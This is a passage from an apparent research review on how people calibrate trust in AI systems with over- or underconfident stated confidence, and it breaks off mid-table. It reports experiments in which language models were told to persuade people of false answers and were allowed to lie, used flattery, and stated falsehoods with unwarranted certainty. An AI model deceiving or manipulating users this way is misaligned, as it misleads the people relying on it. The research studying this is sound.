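Each person worked with one of four AIs for all 50 trials. All four were right half the time and differed only in the confidence they stated for their right and wrong answers. The typical figures below are the middle values of the distributions the researchers used.

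| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong answers at first than people with the standard AI, but overconfidence didn't slow their learning. Their acceptance of wrong answers fell by 43 percentage points, compared with 30 points in the standard group, and both groups ended just under 20%. They didn't become too suspicious either, since by the end they accepted 92% of the right answers, compared with 90% in the standard group.

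The reversed AI was much harder to learn from because its high confidence was a sign of error. In this group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. According to the model that Li and Steyvers fitted, these people learned to ignore the AI's stated confidence, while the successful learners learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error. Ignoring stated confidence would be sensible with an assistant that sounds equally sure of everything.

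### Trust and sensitivity

The model describes what a person makes of the AI's percentage. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, then

log-odds of v = b + w × log-odds of c

The first term, b, is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in every answer. The second, w, is sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes each percentage at face value, and someone with w = 0 ignores it. Someone with a negative w believes an answer less when the AI states higher confidence.

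After each trial, both terms change in proportion to the prediction error (outcome − v), much as in the simple model of noticing and updating:

new b = b + (learning rate for trust) × (outcome − v)

new w = w + (learning rate for sensitivity) × (outcome − v) × log-odds of c

Suppose the AI is 90% confident and wrong. On average, people began with baseline trust b = 0.60 and sensitivity w = 0.69. The log-odds of 90% is 2.20, so the log-odds of v is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or about 2.12. This gives v = 89%. Because the AI was wrong, the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. With the overconfident AI, the learning rates after an error were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Baseline trust therefore falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19, and sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.

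The next table shows what this does to the person's belief in later answers, and compares it with a mistake made at 50% confidence.

| Stage | Belief in a "50%" answer | Belief in a "90%" answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65% | 89% |
| After a mistake at 50% confidence | 58% | 86% |
| After a mistake at 90% confidence | 55% | 82% |
| After that confident mistake and then a right answer at 90% | 56% | 88% |

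The confident mistake damages trust more, as the calibration hypothesis predicts, but one right answer at 90% restores most of the lost belief in "90%" answers. The learning rate for sensitivity was 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones, so people quickly came to believe the AI's highest percentages. For an answer at 90%, the baseline trust and sensitivity terms together give a right answer about four times the weight of an equally surprising error. The higher learning rate for baseline trust after errors is therefore weak evidence that people penalize confident mistakes especially heavily.

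### An overconfident AI that rarely made confident mistakes

These learning rates make sense given what people saw. The overconfident AI typically stated 50% confidence when it was wrong and 88% when it was right. Under the distributions that Li and Steyvers chose, about one wrong answer in 70 would have a stated confidence of 80% or more. Each person saw about 25 wrong answers, so about 70% of people would never have seen a wrong answer with confidence that high.

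The AI counted as overconfident because its middling percentages were far too high. For example, answers it gave with 60% confidence were almost never right. Accepting every answer at 80% or above and rejecting the rest would have given close to the best possible accuracy of 97%. By the end, people's beliefs were close to this rule. The fitted values imply that they thought a "50%" answer had a 13% chance of being right and a "90%" answer had about a 99% chance.

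*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This differs from calibration, because an AI can be badly overconfident on average and still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, as this one was. The payroll clerk's assistant doesn't show this difference in confidence, so she would need to use something else, such as the topic, to decide which answers to check.

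Confident mistakes were common only with the reversed AI. People accepted 68% of its wrong answers at first and 35% at the end. Acceptance fell by about as many points with the standard AI, but at the end people still accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers from the reversed AI.

The set-up also made errors unusually easy to learn from. People saw those 25 or so errors in a session that typically took nine minutes, while an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time would take about 500 answers to make that many. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, but they note that real users can often do some checking themselves.

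### Five confident mistakes in a row

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that focused on confident mistakes. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer to a question and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then found out whether they had won. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers.

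The control group answered 60 questions with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A second group used the same kind of AI, except that on questions 11 to 15 it was always wrong, with a confidence of at least 70%. This group's bets averaged 5 cents and were right 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group.

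This damage may come from the AI's high confidence in its mistakes, the number of mistakes, or both. The second group saw five errors in a row, when five questions would normally bring one or two. No group saw five mistakes in a row stated with low confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the errors themselves.

In another group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 correctly but gave its confidence as only 10% to 40%. These participants saw fewer errors than the control group but still bet less. After those questions, their winnings grew by 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 in the group with confident mistakes. A mismatch between confidence and accuracy can therefore do harm even without extra errors. It remains unclear how much worse a confident mistake is than a hesitant one.

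The bets are also an odd measure of trust, because people bet on their own verdict. Someone who was certain that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. A low bet means that the person was unsure whether the AI was right, which is a little different from distrusting it.

### Lasting distrust: learning or overshoot?

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes. The groups were small, with between 27 and 39 people each.

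| Confident mistakes in a row | Average bet, last 20 questions | Bets that were right, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

By the last 20 questions, people who had seen the AI make five mistakes could again tell good answers from bad ones almost as well as anyone, but their bets had not recovered. They bet 5.3 cents per question, compared with the control group's 6.8. Wins and losses were equal in size, so someone who is right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents for every cent staked. At that rate, they gave up about 1.2 cents per question by betting less, so by this estimate they had become too cautious.

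Their caution had some justification, though. Outside the bad patch, every answer with a confidence of 70% or more was right. A participant who tallied all such answers over the whole session would have counted about 14 right and 5 wrong (74% right), while one in the control group would have counted about 16 right and none wrong. Nobody told participants that the bad patch was over, and an AI that has been confidently wrong five times in a row might be confidently wrong again.

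The timing weakens this defence. Just after the bad patch, the same tally would have been about one right answer in three, and it then rose steadily to 74%. Bets should have risen with it, but they stayed roughly flat. So the initial drop in bets looks like learning, but their failure to recover looks more like overcorrection. The comparison is rough because the average bets also include answers with low confidence.

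Lasting distrust can lead users to reject correct answers from a system that is mostly right. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people 30 problems with feedback and asked them after each one how much they trusted the AI. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. These are correlations, and doctors with little trust in the AI may have differed from the others in other ways.

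The doctors used a well-calibrated AI. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested an overconfident one with members of the public on science questions, and it produced the most moments of low trust. But the overconfident AI was again also less accurate, with 64% of its answers right compared with 71% for the calibrated version.

People do not usually overshoot when they learn about an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials of each and feedback every time. After each trial, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, implies.

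For example, suppose someone expects 80% accuracy and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, eight of them right. After one error, the tally is 8 out of 11, so their estimate should fall to 73%. If they update at half speed, it falls only to about 76%.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data behind that average. They found that 67% of the reported beliefs didn't change after feedback, while the rest moved about as far as Bayes' rule implies. People may have rounded away some small shifts, but the pattern suggests that they often learn in jumps. They were more likely to change their reported belief when the outcome was further from what they expected. If a confident style raises users' expectations, each error they discover might therefore be more likely to change their beliefs. This is only a possibility, because the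 experiment didn't vary style.

### Distrust that spreads to other topics

To learn well about an AI's errors, users need to learn where they occur. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia with maths questions and putting the confident mistakes in only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. People did notice where the mistakes were, but their bets fell more than half as much on the type without confident mistakes.

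Biswas and colleagues found a similar carry-over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy was 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. When people finished one task with 10 points more faith in the AI, they started the next with 3 to 4 points more. A letter from the tax office about an error in a cross-border case could therefore make the payroll clerk doubt the AI's answers about ordinary salaries too.

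In both experiments the topics were plainly separate, whereas the clerk has to draw the line between ordinary and cross-border questions herself.

### Overconfident advisers who keep their influence

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the reassuring result from Li and Steyvers. Its 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and said how sure they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers in turn.

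One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 percentage points more confident on average. Another was 20 points less confident. Anyone who had learned how each adviser's stated confidence related to its accuracy should have corrected for the difference. The analysis of the first experiment, which had 46 participants, excluded the first third of the trials with each adviser to give people time to learn.

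Advisers who were more confident on average still had more influence. By the fitted estimates, an adviser who was 20 points more confident gained about 0.06 in weight of advice, the same as an adviser who was 20 points more accurate. A statistical model that used the available information optimally would have given the more accurate adviser about 0.17 extra and the more confident one about 0.03. People did scale down the confident adviser's percentages, but only about two fifths as much as they should have.

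People judged the advisers' accuracy better than they used their advice. When Zonca and colleagues asked at the end of each block how often the adviser had been right, people did not rate the more confident adviser as reliably more accurate than themselves. They seem to have learned how accurate it was but failed to apply this when they saw a high confidence number next to an answer. In a second experiment, 43 people read each adviser's accuracy and average confidence before they started, and the same bias appeared, so more feedback would probably not have removed it.

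The extra influence did little harm in this experiment. Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.36, when equally accurate opinions deserved about 0.5, so giving the adviser more weight was often right. With the more confident adviser, their final accuracy was 3 points below the best achievable, a gap that could be due to chance. The extra influence could do more harm if the adviser were less accurate than the participant, but the experiment had no adviser who was both less accurate and more confident.

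The effect of overconfidence wore off in Li and Steyvers' experiment but persisted in Zonca and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Li and Steyvers' participants only had to find the percentage above which the AI's answers were good. Zonca and colleagues' participants had to weigh an adviser's 80% confidence against their own 60%, and confidence percentages from different sources mean different things. Stanciu and Fiser's participants, who had to choose between two advisers, failed in much the same way.

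When the clerk knows nothing about a rule and only has to decide whether the assistant's answer is good enough to use, she may learn the assistant's record fairly quickly. But she may keep giving too much weight to its confident tone when she has her own view or a colleague disagrees with it, even after she knows its record.

### From percentages to words

A percentage is easier to learn from than prose because people can find a cut-off such as 80% and stick to it, while a phrase like "this is clearly the case" is harder to place on a scale. When advice came with recorded phrases such as "I'm sure", Pescetelli and Yeung found that people adjusted only slightly after about 100 answers from each advisor.

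*Rel-A.I* (2024) comes closest to studying this with language models. It found that how far people relied on the same expressions of certainty depended on their earlier interactions, the model's warmth and the subject. Experience therefore affects how people interpret confident wording, as it does with percentages. But the study doesn't establish whether users of a confident assistant learn about its errors more slowly than users of a hesitant one.

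Stated confidence might also change how people approach the questions themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered ten rounds of questions, each time giving their own answer before getting any help. Those who saw a language model's answers together with its confidence gave these first answers faster than the other groups, and the difference seemed to grow over the rounds. They also became more confident in themselves. The faster answers may simply reflect practice or boredom. But if people were thinking less, they would have a weaker opinion of their own to compare with the next wrong answer, and would notice fewer errors when nobody pointed them out.

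In most of these experiments, participants were told about the AI's errors immediately after each answer. Jones and colleagues found that without such feedback, people's reliance on an advisor did not correspond to how helpful it had been.

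## Repeated conversations with an assistant that is right or wrong

In most of the repeated experiments with percentages, the AI gave only its answer. A chat assistant also gives reasons and replies to objections, which could help users spot its mistakes or lead them to dismiss their doubts. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues had people talk with a language model several times and controlled how often it was right. None of the experiments varied the model's tone, but one compared having the model argue for its answer with having it state the same answer without arguments.

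### Five conversations with an advisor

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). Intuition was unreliable on these questions, and students got about half of them right.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Its instructions were to persuade the participant of an assigned answer, which could be true or false, and it was allowed to lie.

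In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so researchers could see how its record affected its influence. After each conversation, which typically took just over a minute, participants answered the question again.

Jones and colleagues suggest that an assistant's honest mistakes might be even more persuasive than the arguments of an advisor instructed to persuade, since a model may produce better arguments for an answer it chose itself.

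### With and without feedback

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The table shows the share of students who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Advisor's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

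With feedback, people relied less on an advisor that had always been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no difference.

After four revealed errors, 61% of people still followed the advisor on the fifth question. Each person felt least sure about that question, with an average confidence of only 21%. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with confidence c would switch by chance with probability (1 − c) ÷ 2, which gives about 40% here. The always-wrong advisor therefore still had some influence, but much less than the always-right one.

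People resisted more on the first four questions, where they had firm opinions of their own. When the always-wrong advisor disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The always-right advisor's rate rose from 80% to 95%. So people had learned a good deal by the fourth conversation, but many still followed the bad advisor once they had little else to base an answer on. The payroll clerk might likewise stop believing her assistant about ordinary salaries, which she understands, but still believe it about a tax treaty.

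### Why the students learned so little without feedback

Experiments with human advisors have found some learning without feedback, partly because people can judge an advisor by how often it agrees with answers they feel sure of. Jones and colleagues ruled this out by having both advisors agree with the participant on exactly half of the first four questions. Each participant had confidently answered two of these questions correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right advisor agreed with the two correct answers, and the always-wrong advisor agreed with the two incorrect ones.

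When the advisor disagreed with students in the first four conversations, the always-right one persuaded 83% and the always-wrong one 53%. This difference probably came from the quality of the arguments rather than the advisor's record, because true answers were already more persuasive in the first conversation. Yet the students who had rejected false arguments were just as likely to follow the advisor in the fifth conversation.

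Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. A simpler explanation may be that they noticed very few errors. Two of the always-wrong advisor's four errors matched the student's mistaken belief, so the student had no reason to object. Students rejected the other two just under half the time. If they counted an answer as wrong only when they rejected it, they noticed about 0.9 errors each on average. By the same count, students would have thought the always-right advisor was wrong about 0.3 times.

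The simple model of noticing and updating shows roughly how little this would change their trust. Suppose a student initially expects 80% accuracy and has a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Estimate after four right answers | Estimate after four wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.87 | 0.52 | 34 points |
| Without feedback | 0.84 | 0.79 | 5 points |

The experiment had only about 40 students for each kind of advisor, so it could easily have missed a gap of 5 points. The result without feedback is therefore compatible with either slow learning or no learning, and five conversations are too few to distinguish the two.

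The questions also made errors unusually hard to notice. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The clerk's firm beliefs about ordinary salaries are presumably much more reliable, so she would catch more errors than the students did.

But longer exposure doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants' predictions of a chatbot's behaviour got worse after they talked with it for ten minutes. The study concerned general behaviour, not factual mistakes.

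### Argued answers and bare hints

The third experiment, with 420 students, comes closest to a test of style. Half had conversations as before. The others saw a single line on each question in which "the LLM Assistant" claimed that an answer was correct, without giving reasons. This time, Jones and colleagues also assigned feedback at random and used only advisors that had always been right or always wrong.

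They made the fifth question much harder for the advisor. It was now the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. Every student who switched answers was therefore overrelying on the advisor.

| Advice | Feedback | Switched, advisor always right before | Switched, advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
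| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%, so the format clearly affected how much students relied on the assistant. An assistant that argues for a wrong answer misleads far more people than one that only states it, even after four of its errors have been revealed.

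The effect on learning is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale used. Measured in percentage points, people seem to have learned more about the advisor that argued. With feedback, the difference in persuasion between a good record and a bad one was 46 points for conversations and 19 points for hints. But hints persuaded only 25% of students even when the advisor had always been right, so a bad record could not have reduced that figure by more than 25 points.

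| Difference between a good and a bad record | Conversation | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| In percentage points | 46 | 19 |
| In log-odds | 2.03 | 1.65 |
| As a share of the higher figure | 69% | 76% |

The record mattered far more in conversation than with hints when measured in percentage points, slightly more in log-odds, and slightly less as a proportion. In their main test, which used log-odds, Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between conversations and hints. On their secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, the record made a difference of 37 percentage points in conversation and 18 with hints, a gap that only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

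They think the simplest reading is that conversation and a good record add separately to an advisor's influence. If so, arguing makes people rely on the advisor more but doesn't change how much its record affects their reliance. But the main test was too imprecise to establish this. The reported figures imply a plausible range of about −1.2 to 2.1 for the difference in log-odds. At one end of that range, the record would matter about a third less in conversation than with hints, and at the other end several times more. The 6% who followed a hint from the always-wrong advisor amount to about three people. One more would have reduced the effect of the record on hints from 1.65 to about 1.34.

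Results from the first four questions give some reason to suspect that students learn more slowly in conversation. With feedback, the share of students who gave in when the always-wrong advisor contradicted them fell from 29% to 4% for hints, but only from 61% to 42% for conversations. The fall was larger for hints in percentage points (25 against 19) and in log-odds (2.3 against 0.8). However, only the fall for hints was statistically reliable, and Jones and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference between the two. Each percentage is probably based on only about 25 students, because the advisor disagreed with only half of them on any one question.

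GPT-4.5 also sometimes conceded. Across the experiments, language models that had to defend a false answer conceded in about 2% of first conversations and 13% of fifth ones. Some of the decline seen in conversation may therefore have come from the model conceding more often, which a printed hint can't do, rather than from students learning to distrust it.

### What the comparison with hints leaves out

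A conversation differs from a hint in much more than authority, because it contains reasons, replies to objections and sometimes flattery, and it takes longer. The hint also wasn't hesitant, since it flatly stated that one answer was correct. Students in the hint group read an introduction saying that the message came from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have put some of them off, while the others were led to expect "an advisor".

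The conversations weren't especially authoritative either. The prompt called for a casual, conversational style and limited each message to 300 characters. Appeals to experts, research or institutions appeared in only 6% of all conversations. Advisors who used them persuaded people less often, though the link disappeared after controlling for other strategies. When the advisor's first message flattered the participant, the odds of success were about two and a half times as high. The strategies weren't randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the difference.

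Explanations also help people spot mistakes by giving them something to test. Among students without feedback, the advisor's explanations on the first four questions persuaded 81% when the advisor was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints without explanations persuaded 25% when right and 32% when wrong, so students who got them couldn't tell good advice from bad. But a wrong answer with an explanation still misled more students than a wrong answer without one.

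The reasons helped more when people were already confident in their answer. Across all four experiments, people who started out 90% sure of their answer were about 17 points more likely to accept a true argument against it than a false one. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point.

### Language models and human advisors

The fourth experiment used adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, instead of students. Of these, 263 made the decisions, advised by either GPT-5 or another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. Everyone got feedback. Before the fifth question, the advisor had been right either every time or half the time. The fifth question was now one that people felt sure about, whether or not they had got it right.

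| Advisor | Switched, always right before | Switched, right half the time before |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

In the first conversation, the language model persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 50% for human advisors. Despite this early trust, people still learned from the model's record, which made a 35-point difference to its influence. The human advisors' record made only a 6-point difference, which could be due to chance.

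People may have learned less about the human advisors because these advisors argued badly even when they were right. When defending a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the language model. One advisor claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The human advisors' messages were also about a quarter as long as the model's. Someone who hears poor reasons for a correct answer could easily doubt that the advisor knew it.

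A fluent, well-argued style may therefore help an assistant gain trust from a good record. But a good record added little to trust that was already high, a finding that matters more for users of an unreliable assistant. Persuasion by the always-right model rose from 83% to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost when people see evidence of errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to trust the advisor more as it proved itself.

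The online experiment confirms that people other than students learn from feedback. However, it had no group without feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without it comes only from undergraduates at one American university. These students earned nothing extra for correct answers, and people with more at stake might have paid closer attention.

### Knowing about errors and following the advice anyway

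People's ratings of the advisor often reflected its errors better than their use of it did. In the first experiment, students who had seen the always-wrong advisor fail four times rated their willingness to follow it in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. Yet 61% of these students had just adopted its answer.

Even without feedback, students in the second experiment had some idea of how good the advisor was. On a 7-point scale of how often it had said something incorrect, they gave the always-wrong advisor 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. But they relied on the two almost equally, at 89% and 90%. In the fourth experiment, people recognised that some human advisors had been wrong more often than others, but again relied on them about equally.

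Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be vaguely aware of an advisor's errors but not sure enough to act on that awareness. Or they may judge the advisor by their own choices, so that someone who remembers rejecting several answers concludes that the advisor must often have been wrong. In the second case, the rating would be weak evidence of what the person knew while deciding.

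*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) reports a similar gap in a small pilot with a cybersecurity chatbot. Some participants who doubted the chatbot's inaccurate advice ignored it, but others followed it anyway. One participant said that once their trust was "shattered", they didn't trust the chatbot at all.

A user can get better at estimating how often a system is wrong without changing how much she relies on it. For example, a clerk who tells her manager that the assistant is unreliable on cross-border pay may still copy its answer into the payroll when she has no better one. A presentation style that made her estimate less accurate would do no further harm in that case, because she wasn't acting on the estimate.

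People were also poor at working out why the advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, students thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong advisor had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). It had been told to mislead them, which would have justified rejecting everything it said, whereas an honest advisor with gaps in its knowledge might still be useful on other topics.

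### Ten conversations with an emphatic persuader

People can sometimes learn without feedback if they know enough about the questions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten quiz questions while chatting with a persuader. For 354 of them, the persuader was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for another 354 it was a person who could earn a bonus for persuading them. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy but didn't learn the correct answers until the end.

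When arguing for a wrong answer, Claude persuaded quiz takers 46% of the time, compared with 35% for human persuaders. But Claude's success rate with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the human persuaders' rate didn't change. If the decline was steady, Claude's rate fell from about 53% on the first question to 39% on the tenth. Its success rate when arguing for right answers fell much less, and that drop could be due to chance. Quiz takers therefore seem to have become better at resisting false arguments, not just more suspicious of everything.

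Liu and colleagues also looked at people who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They had followed Claude 73% of the time before this happened and 61% of the time afterwards. With human persuaders, the rate was 60% before and 59% afterwards. People who see through a false argument may know more than others, but that would apply to both kinds of persuader.

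Claude's style was more emphatic than the human persuaders', with fewer hedges and more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Persuaders who used more of these emphatic words also won more agreement, and in a statistical analysis the words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's overall lead of nearly 8 points. So the more emphatic persuader began with more influence and lost it faster, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. This difference in slope doesn't depend on the scale used to measure influence, because the human persuaders' influence didn't fall on any scale.

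However, the wording may not have caused the decline. Claude's messages were about five times as long as the human ones and repeated the same rhetorical patterns more often, so people may have grown tired of them or recognised them as sales tactics. Thinking they were talking to an AI doesn't seem to explain the decline. About half of the people with a human persuader wrongly believed it was an AI, and their resistance to wrong answers didn't grow either, though this group was small.

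These quiz takers learned something without feedback, unlike Jones and colleagues' students. They had twice as many conversations, and their questions were easier. People working alone got 70% of them right, compared with about half of the questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Some of the wrong options were absurd. One question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong, so people didn't need feedback to distrust a persuader who argued for Lassie. Wrong answers about cross-border pay are not so obvious to the clerk, so she is in much the same position as the students.

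## What observation and surveys of real use show

Outside the laboratory, people ask AI systems their own questions and often learn about errors late or not at all. In one study, however, drivers could compare a tool's forecasts with what they earned. Researchers who observe real use can see whether people object to answers or check them, but they seldom control how the system sounds.

### Drivers who saw what they earned

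Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 American drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended which hours to work. It also estimated their earnings from what other drivers had made in the same city at the same hour of the week. Each driver could use the tool for seven days within a two-week period and saw one of four displays:

- the expected total for the week
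- the expected total for each day
- the expected weekly total with a low and a high figure (the 10th and 90th percentiles)
- the same ranges with hedged wording, which gave the average that "a driver following this schedule will earn" instead of an estimate of what "you will earn"

Drivers rated their trust on a five-point scale before they began, after each day's driving and at the end. Chen and colleagues counted a driver as relying on the tool if the driver wanted to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. This measure shows whether drivers were willing to keep using the tool, but not whether they followed its schedule.

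| Display | Trust before use | Trust during the week | Trust at the end | Share relying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly total | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.59 | 32% |
| Daily totals | 3.63 | 3.08 | 3.27 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Hedged ranges | 3.37 | 2.77 | 3.21 | 59% |

The last three columns are model estimates for drivers who felt they had earned less than the tool predicted, so it makes sense to compare figures only within a column.

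Ranges raised trust more than a plain weekly total did before drivers had used the tool (p = 0.028). Once they were driving, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, and by the end it had disappeared. Ranges seem to have raised drivers' initial trust, an effect that faded with experience.

Drivers who saw hedged ranges trusted the tool about 0.8 points less than those who saw the same ranges without hedging, both before and during use. Yet they were more willing to keep relying on it than drivers who saw only a weekly total (p = 0.041), and Chen and colleagues conclude that hedging can support reliance even when trust is low. But the hedged display also had ranges, which the weekly total lacked, and adding hedging to ranges did not significantly change reliance (p = 0.486). Drivers who saw unhedged daily totals also relied on the tool as much as those who saw hedged ranges.

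The link with outcomes was clearer. Drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it, even after the analysis adjusted for their level of trust. They also trusted it more, by about 0.4 points on the first day, but in the fitted model this gap had closed by the fifth. Drivers may have made up their minds by then, or those whom the tool had disappointed may already have left.

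Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished. A missed survey counted as a decision not to rely on the tool, so a driver who was busy that evening was counted the same way as one who had lost faith in the forecasts. None of the differences between displays would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The best-fitting models had no interaction between display and day, so there was no sign that the display affected how quickly trust or reliance changed. But with about eight finishers per display, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

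The study also can't fully separate style from content, because a range gives a driver more information than a single figure. Drivers could compare the estimates with their earnings at the end of the day, but even that comparison was open to interpretation. Two of the seven drivers interviewed wrongly believed that the estimates left out tips and bonuses, so they were comparing the wrong figures. Others attributed errors to their own driving habits or to unpredictable demand.

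### Doubting, checking and relying

Many people encounter an AI assistant on the website of an airline, a hospital or an employer rather than choosing one themselves. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people catch false answers from such systems. They had no participants of their own and found few studies in real settings, so they can't say which customers or patients doubt an answer, check it or act on it.

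Researchers should measure scepticism, checking and reliance separately, because someone can doubt an answer and act on it anyway, or check it and still miss the error. All 18 studies in the comparison looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at scepticism. If a study records only the final decision, researchers can't tell whether nobody doubted a confident answer or people doubted it but were too busy to check.

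An organisation's name can also make an answer seem authoritative, however it is worded. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies often advertise tools that carry warnings about mistakes, and that calling a tool reliable encourages people to treat its answers as already checked. In one case they discuss, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The case shows that people act on such answers, but it doesn't show whether the reason was the chatbot's tone, the airline's name or the effort of looking further.

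### Failures that leave no trace in the chat

Conversation logs show whether users objected to an answer at the time. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users had agreed to make public in exchange for free access. AI models labelled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these failed conversations, the user gave no sign of noticing. In 12%, the user reacted to the failure, and in the other 9%, the user reacted to some problems but not others.

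The 79% figure probably overstates how much users missed. Nearly two thirds of all the conversations contained only one user message, so those users had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, the figure fell to 50%. Users who said nothing may also have spotted the mistake and looked for the answer elsewhere. Many of the failures were reasonable answers to a question the user hadn't asked, rather than factual errors.

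One of the most common types was the confidence trap, Potts and Sudhof's term for cases in which the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. The logs can't show whether users would have caught more of these mistakes if the assistant had sounded less sure, because acceptance is part of the definition and the classification has no matching category for hesitant errors that users accepted.

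The labels are also less certain than they first appear. When two AI models judged which conversations contained a confidence trap, their agreement score was 0.92 if both worked from the same summary of warning signs, but 0.51 if they read the conversations themselves (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original questions. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and the labelling model still classed most of the remaining failures as invisible. No user saw these new answers, so the result can't show whether people today would notice the errors. If errors are this much rarer, users get fewer chances to learn from them.

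### Skilled users and polished work

Some users object far more often than others. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a second study of the same service with conversations up to July 2025, used an AI model to rate how skilfully each person used the assistant. The most skilled users' conversations contained more failures, partly because these users set harder tasks, but they reacted to many more of the failures.

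| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
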